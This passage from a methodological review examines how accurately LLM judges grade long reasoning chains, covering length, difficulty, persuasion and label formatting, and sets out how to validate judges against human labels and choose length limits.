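These scores come from a hard subset of items that at least one judge got wrong, so they overstate how often padding causes errors. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most measures. The comparison between the two columns is more useful. Llama-3.3-70B handled a change of style but not a change of length, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled both equally well.

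Even this doesn't isolate the ability to read a long text. Li and colleagues padded only the flawed answer, so a judge that prefers longer answers would also fail. The missing experiment would add harmless text to a reasoning chain with a known error and check whether the judge still finds the error. A fall in accuracy couldn't then come from a harder problem or more errors. Chen and colleagues found that the effect of length differs between kinds of text, which also suggests that a general weakness with long inputs isn't the whole explanation.

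### Harder problems

Hard problems tend to produce long chains, and their solutions may also be harder to judge. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied the second effect using 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. GPT-4o and 14 open models each served as both generator and judge. The judge read a complete solution without a reference answer, explained its assessment, and then declared the solution correct or incorrect based on the final answer.

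Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it in 64 attempts each. As problems got harder, judges accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions, but their ability to reject incorrect ones showed no clear trend.

The explanation seems to be that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct solution. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check GPT-4o's explanations for mistakes in solving the problem. These mistakes became more common as problems got harder, and on hard problems they appeared in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct solution.

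This way of judging can do worse than guessing. If a judge always answers a three-option question wrongly, it rejects every correct solution, because none matches its own answer, and accepts about half of the incorrect ones, because they make the same mistake. On an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions, it would be right only 25% of the time. Some judges did score below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the same mechanism.

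Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode produce long reasoning of their own before judging. Like the other judges, they accepted fewer correct solutions as difficulty rose, but they also caught fewer incorrect ones. Greater difficulty can therefore make judges of this kind miss errors as well as reject correct solutions.

How often a judge catches errors also depends on which model wrote the solution. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so a difference in problems can't explain the gap. Weaker generators more often made errors that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves, making basic arithmetic mistakes or giving no final answer. Stronger generators tended to make an early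 mistake and then reason consistently from it. If a dataset combines short chains from a weak generator with long chains from a strong one, the judge will miss more errors in the long chains even if length itself has no effect.

A stronger judge helped on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics accuracy levelled off at about 65%, giving correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. The study's strongest judges included GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. Today's leading models can solve many more of these problems, so the point at which a problem becomes too hard to judge is now higher.

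Difficulty alone can produce an apparent length effect. In the invented example below, the judge accepts 95% of correct chains on easy problems and 75% on hard ones, regardless of chain length.

| Chains | Share from easy problems | Share from hard problems | Correct chains accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 20% | 91% |
| Long | 20% | 80% | 79% |

Comparing short and long chains would show a fall of 12 points, even though length has no effect. Comparing them within the easy problems, or within the hard ones, would show no fall. The most direct way to separate the effects of length and difficulty is to collect several chains per problem from the same generator and compare the short and long ones for the same problem. The comparison should also separate chains with right final answers from those with wrong ones, because wrong answers may come with longer chains.

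Another check is to have the judge solve each problem several times without seeing the chain. If grading accuracy falls with length only on problems the judge can't solve, difficulty is the likely cause. If it also falls on problems the judge solves every time, something besides difficulty is involved.

### Persuasion

A reasoning chain can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this by showing judges the same answers with and without their chains. They used 500 questions from each of two factual question sets (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and two mathematics sets (GSM8K and MATH-500). Without reasoning first, the judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Tu and colleagues counted "uncertain" as a rejection.

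The results below are for Natural Questions, where Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of the questions correctly. Each cell gives the figure with the chain hidden, then with it visible. Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers as shares of all 500 answers. The last two columns convert these to error rates, which are the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected.

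| Judge | Answers accepted (%) | Agreement with the truth (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 88.0 | 58.2 → 33.2 | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32.2 → 63.6 | 79.4 → 52.8 | 19 → 57 | 25 → 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4 → 79.0 | 54.0 → 41.4 | 58 → 74 | 6 → 6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 → 41.2 | 74.0 → 74.0 | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 → 35.4 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 |
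| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 → 18.8 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 |

Seeing the chain made the weaker judges much more likely to accept wrong answers. Qwen3-8B switched from correctly rejecting an answer to wrongly accepting it on 34.0% of all questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on only 0.6%, and on 16.6% it rejected a wrong answer it had accepted before seeing the chain.

Claude's improvement is less clear than its agreement score suggests. With the chain visible, it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its agreement still rose because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, with the same error rates, showing the chain would lower its agreement from about 81% to 74%. Some of the extra rejections may be answers Claude judged probably right but not certain.

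On GSM8K, the effect was reversed because 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the chains, but only because it accepted 99% of the answers. On a balanced sample of 140 answers to MATH-500 problems, where accepting everything would score 50%, seeing the chains lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%. A dataset in which nearly all the answers are right can therefore completely hide a judge's tendency to accept wrong ones.

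Strong judges were persuaded too when the chains came from a stronger generator. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4% of its answers to Natural Questions right. When the judges saw its chains, Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement fell from 90.0% to 55.8%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch.

Tu and colleagues tested what in a chain affects the judge by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, on topics such as the Earth's orbit and the boiling point of water. The test used a different sample from Natural Questions, in which 44.8% of the answers were right, and did not include Claude as a judge. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted.

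| Judge | Chain hidden (%) | Chain unaltered (%) | Sentences at the start (%) | Sentences at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Nearly every judge accepted fewer answers after the insertion, especially when the inserted sentences came at the start. Making some of them false usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more false ones had no consistent effect. For example, GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers with one false sentence at the start and 23.4% with several.

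A judge that accepts fewer answers isn't necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of answers when the four inserted sentences came first, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones. These sentences add very little length but change the verdicts drastically, presumably because they look out of place. A researcher who tests the effect of length by padding a chain with irrelevant text may therefore measure the judge's reaction to the irrelevance rather than to the length.

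The stronger effect at the start suggests that judges give more weight to how a chain begins. If so, they may also miss errors late in a long chain. The evidence for this is indirect, because the inserted sentences weren't errors in the argument.

Tu and colleagues varied whether the judge was given the chain but didn't vary its length. Their results show that including the chain can lead a judge to accept wrong answers, but not that longer chains have a stronger effect. The effect might also be weaker for judges that reason before giving a verdict. To test whether length matters, one could group the answers by chain length and compare each group's verdicts with and without the chain. The problems and answers are the same in both conditions, so difficulty can't explain a change in verdicts. If longer chains have a stronger effect, including the chain should increase wrongly accepted answers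 most in the group with the longest chains.

### The work of writing the labels

A judge that has to give step numbers may lose count and return wrong labels even when it understands the chain. Suppose people find errors at steps 40 and 95, and the judge spots both but skips one step when counting between them, so it reports 40 and 94. A strict comparison then counts a missed error and a false alarm, and every later label will also be off by one. Longer chains give the judge more chances to miscount, and chains on AIME problems can run to hundreds of steps. Miscounting is a plausible but unmeasured cause of lower accuracy on long chains. An easy check is to count a label as correct if it falls within one or two steps of the human label. If accuracy recovers, the judge is probably miscounting.

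A judge that must copy out the whole chain with labels inserted may also drop a sentence or change its wording, and a program may then be unable to match the labels to the original text. The output grows with the chain, so the judge may run out of space before it finishes or, as in the pilot with 6,000-token segments, get stuck repeating itself. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often did not follow the required format or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. When the verdict and explanation conflict, the judge may have assessed the answers correctly but reported the wrong verdict.

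The chain may also be too long for the judge's context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges were more accurate when the whole prompt fitted in the window than when the researchers had to truncate it. The drop in accuracy was often substantial for models with small windows. A judge can't find an error in text it never received, so this kind of failure doesn't measure its ability to read long chains.

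Some models reject inputs that are too long. In Subramanian's tests, d1-ultra, a decision model with a 32,000-token window, scored 76.3% on the 4K items, 19.5% on the 32K items and 0% on the 64K items. It failed to answer 92 of the benchmark's 243 items, which Subramanian counted as wrong. Its accuracy was about 74% on the items it did answer, but those were presumably the shorter ones, so this figure isn't a fair estimate for long inputs either.

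Studies differ in how they score a missing verdict, and this can change the apparent effect of length. Zhou and colleagues count a missing verdict as half right, while Subramanian counts it as wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the chains it grades but returns no verdict for 10% of the long ones. Its accuracy on long chains is 72% if missing verdicts count as wrong, 77% if they count as half right, and 80% if the researcher leaves them out.

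To test whether a judge does worse on long chains because it has more to read or because it has more labels to write, a researcher can keep the whole chain in the prompt but ask for only one section's label at a time. If accuracy on long chains recovers, the drop came from having to write many labels at once.

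## Testing a judge at each length before relying on it

A researcher can't learn from published results how a particular judge will do on a particular dataset, so they need human labels on a sample that includes chains of every length. The researcher defines the labels, draws the sample, has two people label it independently, measures how well they agree, and compares the judge with them at each length. The researcher should choose the judge's prompt using different chains from those used for the reported result.

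### Defining the labels

The human labelers and the judge have to apply the same rule. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared human and judge labels on 900 short answers to factual questions. GPT-5-mini's kappa with the human labels was 0.41 when its prompt counted any claim the reference answer didn't support as an error. It was 0.74 when the prompt counted only contradictions and false details, the rule the people followed. Only the first prompt marks a correct answer wrong for including a true detail that isn't in the reference. Longer answers have more room for such details, so a mismatch between the rules could look like an effect of length.

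A small pilot shows whether two people read the definitions the same way. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) labels behaviors such as stereotyping and overthinking in chains about questions that test for social bias. On a pilot of 12 chains, its two annotators had a kappa of 0.25 for whether a chain acknowledges possible bias, and 0 for whether it reflects on the question's intent or framing. After the definitions were refined, both kappas were 1.00, but on the same 12 chains, so the annotators could still have disagreed on others. A second small batch would have tested that.

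The researcher also needs to decide in advance what counts as a match. In *MR-Align* (2025), two people gave each of 775 reasoning steps one or two labels. They chose identical labels for 51% of the steps, but for 83% one person's labels included all of the other's. Agreeing on where an error occurs is harder still. In a pilot on 18 chains for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the chain contained an error. They named the same first faulty step only 43% of the time, or 64% if steps one apart counted as a match.

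### Drawing the sample

The researcher first divides the dataset into length bins, counting tokens with the same tokenizer throughout. Bins with fixed edges, such as 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, make datasets comparable, but the longest bin may contain few chains. Bins with equal numbers of chains avoid this, but their edges depend on the dataset, and the last bin may mix moderately long chains with extremely long ones. A good compromise is to fix the edges and then draw the same number of chains from each bin. The researcher should set the edges before seeing the judge's results and keep chains that hit the token limit in a separate group.

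*SciIntBench* (2026) uses this kind of design but varies prompt style instead of length. Three people labelled 200 responses to each of five styles of prompt, and the paper reports agreement for each style. Agreement was lowest for prompts that concealed their purpose, both among the people and between people and judges. A test of length could replace the five styles with length bins.

Each length bin needs enough chains with the label and enough without it. In one check in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge decided whether responses described their own method faithfully, and it agreed with the human label on 102 of 105. But it had called every response faithful, so it missed all three unfaithful ones and its kappa was 0. A single bin can easily be this unbalanced. For example, Ramineni and colleagues label a chain as overthinking if it returns to the same answer options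 more than three times, which a short chain has little room to do. Chains with this label averaged 885 tokens, and the others averaged 378.

Suppose a length bin has 50 chains, 5 of them contain errors, and the judge catches 4. Its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 38% to 96%. If 25 of the chains contain errors and the judge catches 20, sensitivity is still 80%, but the interval is narrower, from 61% to 91%. Keeping the same proportion of chains with errors in every bin also stops F1 and kappa from changing just because errors are more common at some lengths.

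Before people label the chains, a researcher can use the final answer as a rough guide to which ones contain errors. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) sampled 255 chains with wrong answers and 45 with right ones for each task. It included the right ones partly to have examples of sound steps near the end of a chain. But a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 24 of the 154 chains with a correct answer contained a reasoning error.

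The automatic answer check can also be wrong. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in a chain, had the model continue from it, and recorded whether the model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. On one set of hard problems, people reviewed 35 continuations that a program had marked wrong and found that 14 had reached the right answer. In most of those 14, the program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the answer.

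The judge's overall accuracy depends on the share of chains with errors, so oversampling those chains changes it. The researcher should report sensitivity and specificity for each length bin, and weight the results by the dataset's real proportions before giving an overall accuracy.

### Labelling by two people

Jia and Mu's main check is a good model for how to do the labelling. Two annotators independently labelled 500 continuations, each in a different random order and without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed on 97.4%, with a kappa of 0.93. Random order matters when comparing lengths, because annotators who leave the long chains until last will be most tired when they read them.

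The researcher should calculate the annotators' agreement in each bin before anyone settles their disagreements. In *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), two people labelled 200 records of coding agents with a kappa of 0.65 before a third person settled their disagreements. The person who settles disagreements shouldn't see the judge's label. Jia and Mu resolved 12 disagreements in favor of whichever annotator matched their automatic label, and they acknowledge that this could raise the measured agreement by up to 12 items in 500.

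The judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside the people's agreement with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two people who labelled the same 30 items had a kappa of only 0.395. The judge's kappa with them on those items was 0.405 to 0.469, about as good as theirs with each other. A researcher who saw only the judge's score might blame the judge, when the main problem was an ambiguous label.

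### Comparing the judge with people in each bin

In this invented example, people have labelled 50 chains in each of four bins, and the judge gives one verdict per chain.

| Tokens | Judged correctly | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 47 of 50 | 94% | 84–98% |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Over 8,000 | 33 of 50 | 66% | 52–78% |

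These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual "plus or minus" margin when samples are small or accuracy is close to 100%. For 47 out of 50, the usual margin would give an upper limit above 100%. If the judge is right on a share p of n chains, the interval is the center plus or minus the half-width, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

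For 40 out of 50, the center is 0.779 and the half-width 0.109, so the interval is 67% to 89%.

The intervals for neighboring bins overlap, but that doesn't rule out a difference, so it's better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. The difference between the two longest bins is 14 points, with an interval from −3 to 30, so it could be zero. The difference between the shortest and longest bins is 28 points, with an interval from 13 to 42. The sample shows that accuracy declines with length, but not exactly where the decline begins, which matters when choosing a length limit.

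More labels narrow the interval, but slowly. This table assumes that the judge is right on 80% of the chains in a bin.

| Labelled chains in the bin | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% |
| 20 | 58–92% |
| 50 | 67–89% |
| 100 | 71–87% |
| 200 | 74–85% |
| 400 | 76–84% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many labels. With 100 chains per bin and the same accuracies, the difference between the two longest bins would be clear. Detecting the difference between the two shortest bins, with accuracies of 94% and 90%, would take about 350 chains per bin. At DeltaBench's average of $15 per chain, four bins of 50 would cost about $3,000 and four bins of 350 about $21,000.

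*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, Google's guide for web developers on Chrome for Developers, recommends collecting 30 to 50 examples rated by people. That may be enough to find obvious faults in a prompt. But dividing them among four length bins leaves only about ten chains in each, so a measured accuracy of 80% could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 49% to 94%.

The Wilson interval also assumes that the chains are independent. Eight chains on the same problem aren't, because a single mistake about the problem may cause the judge to misgrade all eight. Labels on steps from the same chain aren't independent either, so 5,000 steps from 50 chains carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated steps. Valjakka and colleagues had three answers to each question, so they calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions at random, keeping each question's three answers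 together, and recomputing kappa each time. A researcher with step labels can resample whole problems in the same way.

### Choosing the prompt on separate chains

The choice of prompt can greatly affect how often a judge agrees with human labels. Jia and Mu tried four judge prompts, and agreement ranged from 20% to 84%. The prompt they had used for their main results reached 63%. In that prompt, they instructed the judge to count an error as corrected if the continuation used the right value, even if it never mentioned the error. The annotators usually labeled such cases as the model ignoring the error.

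Choosing the best of several prompts also makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts on 20 chains, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one prompt scores 90% or more on those 20 chains. In practice prompts tend to fail on the same chains, so the effect is smaller, but the best prompt's score will still be higher than its true accuracy on average.

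Anyone testing a judge should choose the prompt on one set of chains and report its accuracy on another. *ProcCtrlBench* divides its 200 records into 80 for development, 40 for calibration and 80 for the final evaluation, and each part includes records from every source. For a length comparison, both sets need chains from every length bin, because a prompt chosen only on short chains may fail on long ones, for instance by requiring more output than the judge can finish.

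Small or easy samples can mislead too. In an earlier pilot by Jia and Mu, the judge agreed with a person on 91% of 23 items from the hard problem set. These items were easy, the judge had labelled none of them as a correction, and agreement was lower in the larger study. That study oversampled items on which the four prompts disagreed, which helps compare the prompts but makes the judge look worse than it is overall. Jia and Mu therefore included 60 random items to estimate its ordinary performance.

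### What published checks leave out

Many studies test their judge against people, but few report the results by length. Ramineni and colleagues had two people label 100 chains. They describe using 21 chains to choose the judge and prompt and 86 for the final test, although these add up to 107. They dropped two labels on which the judge's kappa with people was below 0.3. One, for chains that end unresolved, had an accuracy of 77% but a kappa of 0.07. The published kappas cover the full labelled set, including the chains used to choose the judge, so they may be slightly high.

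They deliberately oversampled chains with wrong answers but didn't balance the sample by length. The generators could write at most 2,048 tokens, so even a breakdown by length couldn't have measured the judge's reliability on chains of 5,000 or 10,000 tokens.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity to make it use a chosen reasoning strategy, such as backtracking. Judges decided whether the altered output showed the strategy more clearly than the original. They agreed with people on 82% of 200 outputs, and on 75% to 85% for each of the five strategies. With only 40 outputs per strategy, the interval is 60% to 86% for the lowest figure and 71% to 93% for the highest, which is too much overlap to show that any strategy is harder to judge. The method generates 512 tokens at a time, and the agreement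 figures aren't broken down by length.

In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) had GPT-5-mini label every token in 1,000 chains by its function, such as symbolic mathematics or grammar. When they ran it again on the same chains, over 90% of the labels matched on average. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be inaccurate if it makes the same mistakes every time. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also inspected 20 chains by hand and saw no systematic problem, but they give no accuracy figure.

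Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, shows that a judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. Two small judges scored 300 responses three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97% of responses, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average of nine human ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 92% and 0.34. Google advises measuring consistency and agreement with people separately, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Repeat runs are still useful because they can show that a judge contradicts itself more often on long chains, and contradictory answers can't all be correct.

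| Study | What it compares | Sample | Result | Typical length | Broken down by length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramineni and colleagues | Judge with people | About 100 chains | Kappa 0.30–0.84 for the labels kept | At most 2,048 tokens | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Judges with people | 200 outputs | 82% agreement | 512 tokens | No |
| Singh and Hakkani-Tür | Judge with itself | 1,000 chains | Over 90% agreement | About 250 tokens | No |
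| Valjakka and colleagues | Judges with a person | 900 answers | 4–5% disagreement on short answers, 18–19% on long ones | At most 128 tokens | Yes |

Valjakka and colleagues break down judges' disagreement with the main annotator by answer length. Their three best judges, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. All seven judges disagreed more as answers got longer. These answers are far shorter than reasoning chains, but the other studies could have included the same breakdown, since it needs only a token count for each answer.

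### How reliable people are on long chains

This procedure treats the human labels as correct, but people may also do worse on long chains. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of chains at every length, while the human label is right on 95% of short chains and 85% of long ones. If their errors are independent, the judge agrees with the human label on 86% of short chains and 78% of long ones. The judge appears to do worse on long chains, although only the human labels are less accurate there. Two such annotators would agree with each other on about 91% of short chains and 75% of long ones, so measuring how often annotators agree in each length bin would reveal the problem.

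Valjakka and colleagues had a second person label 300 of the answers. They compared complete answers with those cut off at the token limit, which are the longest. The table shows kappa with the main annotator.

| Compared with the main annotator | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second person | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

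The judges' agreement fell much more than the second person's, so unreliable human labels probably don't explain the whole decline. Human agreement may not have fallen at all, since the intervals for the two figures, 0.73 to 0.91 and 0.61 to 0.86, overlap. The groups also differ in the source of their questions, not only in length. About three quarters of the cut-off answers come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and the two people agreed less on that set than on the others.

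For texts of thousands of tokens, the evidence is mostly indirect. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), people read reasoning chains to judge whether the model's behavior would be safe. Agreement among those who had seen labelled examples first was only 0.29 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Annotators called the work tiring and slow, and some used the chain's length as a clue. If people treat length as a sign of trouble, their labels will vary with length for that reason alone.

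*MemTrace* (2026) studies logs of over a million tokens from systems that give language models a long-term memory. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of cases in the first round, but the paper doesn't break the results down by length. Published labels can also contain mistakes. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) examines TRAIL, a benchmark of agent records, and finds that annotators marked related errors in inconsistent places and sometimes gave reasons that contradicted the marked text.

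High human agreement may also result from discarding difficult cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for locating the decisive error in one group of agent records. But the benchmark, and therefore the kappa, includes only records where at least two of three annotators had already agreed on the location. *ProcessBench* (2024) used up to five annotators per solution to find three who agreed. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, discarded about 15% of items during annotation. If people disagree more about long chains, this selection removes more of them and leaves the easier ones. Researchers should report how many chains they discarded from each length bin.

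Researchers can measure what annotators miss by planting known errors in some of the chains, as *ReasoningLens* does to test models. If annotators find 18 of 20 planted errors in short chains but only 12 of 20 in long ones, the long chains need another reading. Mixing long and short chains in each session and limiting the length of sessions should also help with fatigue.

### When people can't read the whole chain

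At some length, it becomes impractical for people to read everything. The failed agent records in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 read each record and suggested where the errors might be, then one person checked the suggestions and corrected or discarded them. The researchers chose a model they weren't testing, so no tested model helped write its own answer key. But a person who starts from a list of suggestions may miss an error that isn't on it, and with one annotator per record, agreement between people can't be measured.

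The other option is to show people only part of the chain. For *ARBOR* (2026), which describes a system for finding reasoning failures in long chains, annotators saw each flagged step with the steps around it and could answer "undecided". They reached a decision on 176 flags and confirmed 110 of them (63%). When the system flagged an abandoned line of reasoning, they sometimes couldn't tell from the text whether the model had abandoned it. To check whether a step repeated earlier content, the researchers also showed annotators the earlier step. Annotators likewise need to see any distant part of the chain that an error depends on.

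Checking only the flagged steps measures the judge's precision but not how many errors it misses. To estimate the missed errors, people also have to check a random sample of unflagged steps. Suppose a judge flags 200 of the 10,000 steps in the longest bin. People check 100 flagged steps and find 60 faulty, then check 100 unflagged steps and find 2 faulty. That suggests about 120 errors among the flagged steps and 196 among the other 9,800, so the judge catches only about 38% of errors despite a precision of 60%.

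This estimate is very rough because it depends on only two missed errors. The 95% interval for the share of unflagged steps that are faulty is 0.5% to 7%, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 15% to 69%. Checking 1,000 unflagged steps would narrow these ranges considerably, and may still take less work than reading every long chain in full.

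## Choosing and applying a length limit

Researchers who don't trust a judge on long reasoning chains often apply a length filter, which keeps only items whose chains are shorter than a set number of tokens. *ConCISE* (Qiao et al., 2025), a paper on shortening chains, is a good example because it states both the limit and the reason for it.

### The limits in *ConCISE*

Qiao and colleagues found their judge, Qwen-Max, reliable on chains of moderate length but less reliable above 5,000 tokens. They attribute the decline to the general difficulty language models have with long inputs, and they handled it differently in three parts of the paper.

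| Purpose | Rule |
|---|---|
| Building training data for OverThink, a rival method that keeps only the first reflection after the answer | People labelled the chains over 3,000 tokens |
| Measuring the generator's confidence at the first answer step and at later reflections | Keep 1,000 chains that have correct answers and are under 5,000 tokens |
| Counting reflections in the output of twelve fine-tuned models | Keep the 340 of 500 MATH-500 problems on which all twelve chains are under 5,000 tokens |

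Qiao and colleagues say they observed the decline behind the 5,000 figure, but they don't say how many chains they checked or how often Qwen-Max was wrong at any length. A reader therefore can't tell whether it mislabels 5% or 30% of the chains just under the limit. The figure is plausible given the similar decline on DeltaBench, but the judges there were looking for errors, which is a different task.

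The rules are also inconsistent for chains of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, which people labelled for the training data and the judge labelled for the analysis. Qiao and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it could be sensible, because a model may learn from a wrong label in its training data, whereas scattered errors may partly cancel out in an average. They also state no length limit for their comparison of the training datasets, which relied on the judge too. One of those datasets consists of the longest correct chain out of eight for each question, so it is likely to contain chains over 5,000 tokens.

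A limit of 5,000 tokens also restricts which benchmarks can be studied. On AIME 2024, even the least wordy of the twelve models averages 6,926 tokens, so few problems would fall within the limit. Qiao and colleagues count reflections only on MATH-500.

### Setting the number

A researcher who has measured the judge's accuracy in each length bin can decide how accurate the labels need to be, then raise the limit for as long as each bin's whole confidence interval meets that standard. In the invented example in the previous section, the interval was 79% to 96% for chains of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and 67% to 89% for chains of 4,000 to 8,000. A researcher who needs at least 75% accuracy would set the limit at 4,000 tokens, while one who can accept 65% could set it at 8,000. The accuracy needed depends on the claim, since labelling errors are less likely to overturn a finding that one method halves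 the number of reflections than a finding of a 5% difference.

The researcher should then count how many chains the limit would remove. If it removes most of them, it's usually better to find another way to grade the long ones.

Keeping chains short doesn't guarantee good labels. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) analyses chains from two versions of a Qwen model, which were chosen partly because they produce chains of moderate and similar length. Agreement between annotators was still low, with a kappa of only 0.29 for the reasoning version and 0.15 for the ordinary version. After relabelling under a revised scheme, kappa rose to 0.48 and 0.19. When annotators disagree this much, the label definitions need more work before the researcher considers a length limit.

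### Measuring length

The same text can have different token counts, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, found that tokenizers vary enough across models and types of text to make simple comparisons of token counts unreliable. The variation was smaller in *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, which ran several mainstream tokenizers on one model's outputs and found that the total counts differed by at most 10%. Counts for individual chains may differ by more. Even with a 10% difference, a limit of 5,000 tokens under one tokenizer could correspond to about 4,500 or 5,500 under another.

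A study that compares several generators should count all their chains with one tokenizer, so that the same text passes or fails the length limit regardless of which model wrote it. *TRACE* (2026), which evaluates the structure of arguments in reasoning chains, does this for eight models. If the limit is meant to protect label quality, the judge's own tokenizer is the natural choice. If that tokenizer isn't public, the researcher can use any named public one, as long as they also used it when testing the judge.

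Other units are harder to work with. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) measures 6,000 chains in words, so its lengths are hard to compare with a limit in tokens, particularly when the text contains many formulas. Sentence counts are even less reliable. In *TRACE*, chains from QwQ-32B average 5,199 tokens and 40 sentences, while a set from DeepSeek-R1 averages 3,903 tokens and 197 sentences. That is about 130 tokens per sentence for QwQ and 20 for R1, probably because the two models format their text differently. A limit of 100 sentences would keep a typical QwQ chain and drop a typical R1 chain, even though the R1 chain has fewer tokens.

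Researchers must also decide whether the final answer counts toward the length, since it may be a full written solution. *The Shape of Overthinking* counts only the reasoning. That works for describing chains, but the judge's prompt also includes instructions, the question and sometimes the final answer and a reference answer. Researchers can state the limit for the chain alone if they separately check that the whole prompt fits in the judge's context window.

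*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, shows why this check matters. An earlier version of its judging script made undisclosed cuts, shortening each question to 600 characters, each reference answer to 300 and each response to 500. The researchers removed these cuts and set the judge's context window to fit the longest combination of question, reference and response, with a 25% margin and room for the output. The script now checks whether each item fits, and all 4,128 do.

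### Dropping chains or whole problems

The simplest filter drops each chain that exceeds the limit. This keeps the most data, but each model is then measured on a different set of problems. Qiao and colleagues instead dropped the whole problem whenever any model exceeded the limit, which keeps the set the same for every model but discards more data. They lost 160 of 500 problems, or 32%, because one long chain out of twelve was enough to remove a problem.

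Readers can infer little about any one model from that 32%. Each model might have exceeded the limit on about 2.7% of the problems, with no two doing so on the same problem, or a single model might have exceeded it on all 160. The paper would need to give the count for each model to distinguish these cases. The filter also makes the results depend on which models the researchers compare. Adding a thirteenth model could remove more problems and so change the averages for the other twelve.

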